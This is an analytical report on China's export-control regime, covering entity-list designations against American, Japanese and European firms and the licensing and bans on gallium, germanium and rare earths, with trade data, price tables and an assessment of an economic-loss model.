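The clearest link to semiconductors is TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to establish how, and often by whom, they were made. MOFCOM listed it and its affiliates on 9 October 2025 in a batch of 14 that also included the defence companies Elbit Systems of America and Dedrone by Axon, according to MLex's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list, Mofcom says* (2025). MOFCOM accused members of the batch of military cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. It did not say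 which accusation applied to which company, but the last fits TechInsights best, since its findings can help officials see whether chip controls are working. But this is only one company and its branches, and although the list grew out of a dispute over technology, China has used it mainly against companies that arm Taiwan and as leverage in trade talks.

The truce continues through short extensions. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that MOFCOM suspended the measures against the 11 companies for another two months from 10 November 2026. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that it did the same for 16 American entities it had put on the control list in April 2025. In both cases, Chinese companies must still apply for MOFCOM's permission for each transaction with them.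 *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that Washington also extended its suspension of the rule applying Entity List restrictions to affiliates.

### New targets in 2026

The truce did not stop new listings. On 22 June 2026, MOFCOM added ten more American entities to the control list because Washington had added Chinese firms to its register of companies with alleged military links. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) names drone makers and defence contractors, but also MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two companies central to American efforts to build a rare earth supply outside China. Denying the two companies Chinese dual-use items could also protect China's dominance of the rare earth market, although MOFCOM did not give this as a reason. The same day, the finance ministry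 barred government purchases of products from 46 American entities.

The listings also bar people and companies in any country from passing Chinese dual-use items to the ten listed entities. A distributor in Singapore that resold such a component to Oshkosh Defense, one of the ten, would break Chinese law. China might struggle to collect a fine abroad, but a distributor that depends on Chinese suppliers has good reason to comply.

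China has taken broader measures against Japan. In January 2026 it banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi made remarks about Taiwan. By April it had put 20 Japanese entities on the control list and another 20 on the watch list, and on 29 June it added 20 more to each. USITO's *MOFCOM Adds 40 Japanese Entities to Restricted entity list and Watch List* (2026) places the June additions mainly in defence, aerospace and maritime engineering. According to CMS, exporters to the watch-listed firms must promise that their goods will not strengthen Japan's armed forces. The regulations reserve the watch list for buyers that fail to cooperate with checks. But China added Japanese entities to it in two batches of exactly 20 during a political dispute, which looks more like a policy towards Japan than a response to 40 separate failures to cooperate.

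MOFCOM (2026) next turned to European companies, putting seven EU entities on the control list on 24 April, including the Belgian arms maker FN Herstal. SIPRI reports that the reason was arms sales to Taiwan, but also that the listing came a day after the EU announced sanctions on Chinese suppliers to Russia. MOFCOM (2026) responded more directly in July, listing 14 EU entities within a day of the EU's next sanctions package, which named 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. The EU entities included the German arms maker Rheinmetall and the Polish firm Vigo Photonics. *China hits Europe's defence industry* (2026), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, reports that the batch also covered semiconductor and laser companies. MOFCOM cited non-proliferation obligations as well as the EU's "egregious acts", but the matching numbers suggest that retaliation determined at least the size of the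 list.

China may soon extend its controls to artificial intelligence. On 16 October it proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

### Is China doing what it condemned?

In 2022 China's foreign ministry condemned catch-all rules, company blacklists and the application of national law abroad, but China now has all three. China's State Council Information Office wrote in 2021 that export controls should be "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" and should not obstruct global supply chains. China's ban on dual-use exports to Japan's armed forces is hard to reconcile with the first standard because it singles out one country, and MOFCOM's licensing delays raise doubts about whether China meets the second. In a 2025 survey, European importers complained of long waits, unclear procedures and demands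 for photographs of their production lines.

China defends its controls as lawful. They are based on published Chinese law, but American controls are likewise based on American law, so having a domestic legal basis does not distinguish the two. Article 14 of China's supply-chain regulation refers to international law but lets Chinese authorities decide whether another country has broken it.

China's appeal to national security is more persuasive, at least for arms makers. Few governments would knowingly supply components to a company that arms their likely opponent in a war, and China regards Taiwan as such an opponent. MOFCOM similarly defended its restrictions on Japan as curbing "remilitarization". The argument is weaker for a clothing company or a firm that analyses chips. It is also weaker when China suspends a security measure in return for trade concessions, although Washington did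 much the same with its restrictions on chip-design software.

MOFCOM said in October 2025 that it applied the Unreliable Entity List to "a very small number" of companies that endanger security. Designations had jumped from four to more than 50 in a year, which makes this claim less convincing. The number is still modest by American standards, though, since the US package of December 2024 alone listed about 140.

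The remaining defence is that China is responding to other countries' abuse. A government that objects to the use of export controls as a weapon need not give them up while others use them that way, and Article 48 explicitly provides for retaliation. In a study for the Dutch government's China Knowledge Network, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues conclude that China built its system gradually in response to what it saw as American exploitation of economic dependence, and that the system's main purpose is to enable "deterrence and coercion in economic warfare". These conclusions are compatible, since a threat that deters an American restriction can also coerce a weaker country.

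Retaliation explains the American and July 2026 European listings reasonably well. It explains the measures against Japan less well, because the prime minister's remarks about Taiwan prompted them, not a new Japanese export control. Nor does it justify binding the distributor in Singapore, whose government may have done nothing to China. SIPRI notes that people in China do not generally see a contradiction, because official policy presents the controls as protecting national security in a more hostile world. But the US government defends its own controls in similar terms, and China rejects that defence.

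## How have China's controls on gallium, germanium and other chip materials worked?

China has used its export control powers most visibly on two minor metals, gallium and germanium. It has required export licences for both since August 2023. In December 2024 it banned their export to the United States, then suspended the ban 11 months later. Both metals became much more expensive outside China, but American factories used about as much gallium as before, and no chip plant is known to have stopped for lack of either metal.

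### Two by-products

Most processors and memory chips are made mainly of silicon. Gallium goes into other semiconductors, chiefly gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, which can switch faster than silicon or withstand higher voltages. Manufacturers need them for radio amplifiers in phones, power converters in electric cars, lasers, LEDs and the solar cells on satellites. Schnebele (2026) reports in *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, that integrated circuits account for 73 percent of American gallium consumption and that gallium has no effective substitute in many defence uses. A shortage would therefore probably affect phones and military electronics before the AI processors at the centre of the chip dispute.

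Germanium has less to do with chips. Its largest American uses are fibre optics and infrared lenses, followed by semiconductors and solar cells, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), another USGS summary.

Refiners obtain gallium and germanium as by-products. The main source of gallium is bauxite processing. Plants that turn bauxite into alumina, the raw material of aluminium, can extract gallium from the liquor by ion exchange (Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues, 2024, *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*). Germanium comes from zinc smelting residues and coal ash. A tonne of bauxite contains only about 50 grams of gallium, worth $29 at the average American import price for 2025. An alumina plant may install recovery equipment if the price of gallium rises, but nobody would process more bauxite for the gallium alone.

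China produced about 900,000 kilograms of primary gallium in 2025, or 99 percent of the world total. Russia produced about 6,000 and Japan 3,000. Bauxite, the main source of gallium, is common, and Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, calls the concentration "built rather than geological". China expanded its capacity from 140,000 kilograms a year in 2010 to about 600,000 by 2016, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2021), and a large surplus built up from 2012. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany then stopped production between 2013 and 2016.

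China's share of germanium is less certain. Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, put it at about 60 percent of world production, while S&P Global's *Market Report Germanium* (2026) puts it at more than 90 percent of refining capacity. Production and capacity are different measures, and Tolcin warns that the available production estimates are difficult to verify.

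### One shipment under four sets of rules

In June 2023, a Chinese refiner could sell 100 kilograms of gallium to an American semiconductor wafer maker without an export licence. The metal would have cost about $24,000 at the average price in China.

From 1 August 2023 the refiner had to obtain a licence from MOFCOM and show who would use the metal. The rule covered exports to every country. USGS's *Gallium* (2025) notes that companies outside China found it difficult to rebuild their stocks because each export needed a committed user. A trader could no longer easily buy metal and hold it until a customer appeared. According to SIPRI, China has also learned in far more detail which foreign companies rely on its products through its controls on critical minerals.

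MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) closed this route on 3 December 2024. Its first clause prohibits exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military uses. The second states that China will "in principle" not permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and orders stricter checks on graphite. The notice also makes anyone in any country liable for passing Chinese-made items to Americans in breach of these rules. Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US* describes this broad ban on re-exports as new in Chinese regulation. The refiner could still sell its 100 kilograms to a licensed buyer in Japan, but a Japanese trader who forwarded the metal to the wafer maker would break Chinese law.

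MOFCOM suspended the clause on gallium and the other materials from 9 November 2025, according to the regulatory database ChemRadar. Refiners can now apply for licences again. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the clause on military users stayed in force. This could be awkward for a wafer maker that supplies both phone companies and defence contractors, because it must convince Chinese officials that the gallium will not end up in weapons.

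### From metals to foreign-made goods

China widened its controls in stages and, according to SIPRI, justified them by citing national security and non-proliferation obligations. It added some graphite products in December 2023. Thomson Reuters' *China implements new export controls on antimony and superhard materials* (2024) reports that China added antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond on 15 September 2024, giving the same reasons. In April 2025 China began requiring licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for high-performance magnets.

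The largest expansion came on 9 October 2025. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) lists new controls on more rare earths, processing technology, superhard materials, some lithium batteries and artificial graphite. Under one of the notices, No. 61, China used its new power over foreign-made goods to control those that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese rare earth technology.

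Under Notice No. 61, MOFCOM would also decide case by case on applications connected with logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, memory chips of 256 layers or more, the equipment and materials to make them, and AI research with potential military uses (Mayer Brown, 2025). Smaller nanometre figures denote more advanced logic chips. MOFCOM would in principle refuse applications for foreign military users, companies on China's restricted lists, and subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies (MOFCOM, 2025).

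China suspended these October rules for a year, without repealing them, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists six notices that the suspension covers, including No. 61. The suspension never covered the April 2025 licensing requirements for seven rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). On 24 November MOFCOM separately extended the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, from 28 November to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

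| Control | Start | Where it applies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | All destinations | In force |
| Licences for antimony and superhard materials | September 2024 | All destinations | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports for military use | December 2024 | United States | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | December 2024 | United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
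| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | All destinations | In force |
| Six notices of October 2025 | Announced 9 October 2025 | All destinations, and some foreign-made goods | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, sees the latest extension as a pause in restrictions specific to the United States, not an end to China's export controls. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), which quotes her, also reports that the wider trade truce expires on 10 January. The day after MOFCOM's announcement, the United States announced plans for new tariffs, including a 20 percent tariff on China.

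### What the dates show about retaliation

China banned gallium exports to the United States one day after the American package of chip export controls of 2 December 2024. The ban named only the United States, which suggests that the package triggered it, but the short interval also suggests that officials had prepared the ban in advance. China's new Dual-Use Regulations had taken effect on 1 December, and MOFCOM may have been waiting for an occasion to use them. The dates cannot show whether China would have imposed a similar ban later without the American package.

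The evidence that China was retaliating against chip controls is weaker for the licensing rule of July 2023. The rule came nine months after the first American chip rules and about four months after the Dutch announced theirs, but it applied to all countries, including those with no chip controls. The rare earth licensing requirements of April 2025 followed President Trump's tariffs, so they seem to be more a response to the trade dispute than to chip controls.

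The wording of Notice No. 61 is better evidence of China's motive than its date. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* finds the notice's chip and AI criteria almost identical to those in American controls on China. The notice's ownership threshold for subsidiaries also matched the one Washington had adopted the month before. China is very unlikely to have arrived at all these criteria independently. It may still have had a security motive, since a government may copy a rule because it thinks the rule works.

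### Prices and trade

Tolcin reports that China's exports of germanium metal in the first nine months of the year fell from 36,656 kilograms in 2023 to 18,787 in 2024 and 7,520 in 2025. Buyers probably stocked up in 2023, which would make the decline look steeper than it was. American imports of germanium metal rose by more than half that year.

The USGS figures for the United States show how differently the two metals fared:

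| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal imports (kg) | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Reported gallium consumption (kg) | 19,700 | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
| Average gallium import price ($ per kg) | 432 | 365 | 439 | 580 |
| Germanium metal imports (kg) | 14,000 | 22,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
| Germanium dioxide imports (kg) | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 17,000 |
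| Germanium metal price in Europe ($ per kg) | 1,294 | 1,392 | 1,991 | 4,100 |

American gallium imports more than doubled in the year of the ban. Kumar and Kotasthane attribute this resilience partly to diversification, since Canada, Japan and Germany have overtaken China as direct suppliers. But the United States has diversified its refiners more than its original sources of gallium. Customs statistics record the country that shipped the metal, which is not always the one that first produced it. Producers outside China made only about 9,000 kilograms of primary gallium in 2025, two-thirds of it in Russia. At least 16,000 of the 25,000 kilograms that Americans imported must therefore have been recycled metal, older stock or Chinese gallium. Most of any Chinese gallium would have had to come through other countries while the ban applied.

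Imports exceeded reported consumption by 6,000 kilograms, but manufacturers' stocks barely changed. Traders and refiners may have stored the surplus.

Imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell from 424,000 kilograms in 2022 to 163,000 in 2023 and 110,000 in 2025. Kumar and Kotasthane see this as an effect of China's controls, but China had supplied less than 5 percent of these wafers on average before the licensing rule. The controls could have reduced the trade indirectly by making gallium scarcer for wafer makers elsewhere. However, they are unlikely to explain most of the drop in 2023, because they applied for only five months of that year.

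Some germanium also seems to have got past the ban. Project Blue's *US and EU germanium prices surge as material remains scarce* reports that people in the market believed Chinese material had reached the United States, after which China tightened enforcement. The price gap gave smugglers a strong incentive. In August 2025 germanium cost $2,041 a kilogram in China, down 23 percent from its peak in October 2024. In Europe the price rose from $3,150 at the start of 2025 to $5,380 by October. Traders would normally close such a gap by buying in China and selling abroad, but they could not do so without licences.

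The price of gallium also rose inside China, from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024. Kumar and Kotasthane found that wholesale prices for low-purity gallium abroad roughly matched retail prices in China until July 2023 and exceeded them afterward. Retail prices for high-purity gallium abroad more than tripled.

### The $3.4 billion estimate

Shortly before the ban, Nassar and colleagues estimated what a complete loss of Chinese supply would cost the United States. They assumed that China stopped its net exports of both metals to the whole world for a year. Their model starts with the relationship between price and demand:

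n = 1 − (P′/P)^ε

Here n is the share of consumption that the rest of the world loses, P′/P is the new price divided by the old one, and ε is the price elasticity of demand, or how strongly buyers respond to price. For gallium they estimated ε at −0.53, so a 1 percent price increase reduces demand by about half a percent. After allowing for stocks and spare capacity elsewhere, they calculated a loss of 39.5 percent of consumption, which implies a price about 2.6 times the old one. For germanium they calculated a loss of only 5.5 percent and a price increase of 26 percent, because other countries had larger stocks and produced more of their own.

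The model then applies these shortfalls to data on transactions among 405 American industries and finds the pattern of output closest to the original that the remaining metal can support. It estimates a loss of $3.4 billion in gross domestic product, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. Gallium accounts for most of the loss, and nearly half of the gallium loss falls on semiconductor manufacturers. Higher prices cause only 6 percent of the gallium loss, because the metal is a small part of the cost of the devices that contain it. The rest comes from goods that factories cannot make.

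That shortage did not occur. Reported gallium consumption rose slightly in 2025, and the average import price increased by 32 percent. This does not refute the model, because China banned exports only to the United States and kept supplying other countries, from which metal could still reach American buyers. But the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of the actual ban. Americans spent about $11 million more on gallium metal imports in 2025 than in 2024, and about $16 million more on germanium. These amounts leave out delays, redesigned products and other indirect costs, but they are far smaller than the estimated $3.4 billion.

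The model was less accurate on germanium prices. The average European price doubled in 2025, although exports from China had not stopped completely. Stocks may have been smaller than Nassar and colleagues assumed, or buyers may have hoarded the metal.

Kumar and Kotasthane conclude that China failed to gain sustained leverage over the United States. Annual gallium consumption figures support this, though they may not show shortages that last a few weeks. The conclusion is more speculative for germanium, because USGS has published no estimate of American consumption since 2021 and combined imports of metal and dioxide fell by a quarter in 2025. Kumar and Kotasthane infer that earlier purchases, recycling and a government stockpile made up for the drop, which is plausible but unproven.

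Licensing requirements may have troubled companies outside the United States more than the ban did. SIPRI reports that in some cases they amounted to a ban. At the end of 2025 China said it had begun to grant general licences for rare earths, and some European companies obtained them. However, officials reportedly applied the rules selectively.

### New supply and concessions

Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. In November 2025 the US Department of War awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium from industrial waste. The owner of a zinc smelter in Tennessee has studied a $150 million project that it believes could supply up to 80 percent of American demand for gallium and germanium. Yet Schnebele's figures for 2025 show no primary production outside China, Japan and Russia.

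Cost is a bigger obstacle to producing gallium outside China than physical capacity. Countries that no longer produce gallium have plants that could make an estimated 100,000 kilograms a year, more than five times American consumption, although it is unclear how quickly they could restart. But the Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West* predicts that production in the G7 countries would cost much more than Chinese production. China also has 700,000 kilograms of unused annual capacity and could push prices down just as a new competitor opened. Two-month extensions of the truce add to the risk, because investors cannot know whether gallium will be scarce or plentiful by the time a plant is ready. New plants may therefore need subsidies or guaranteed prices, which Kumar and Kotasthane recommend.

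China has won some concessions on American export controls, but they are hard to credit to its gallium controls. The United States eased its restrictions on chip-design software in exchange for rare earth magnets. It paused the Entity List rule on subsidiaries as part of a truce in which China suspended both its gallium ban and its October rare earth rules. The rare earth rules threatened far more industries than the gallium ban, so they probably mattered more in the negotiations. SIPRI finds that the Trump administration has otherwise maintained or expanded earlier controls on China. The truce was also bilateral, so it did not cover Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment.
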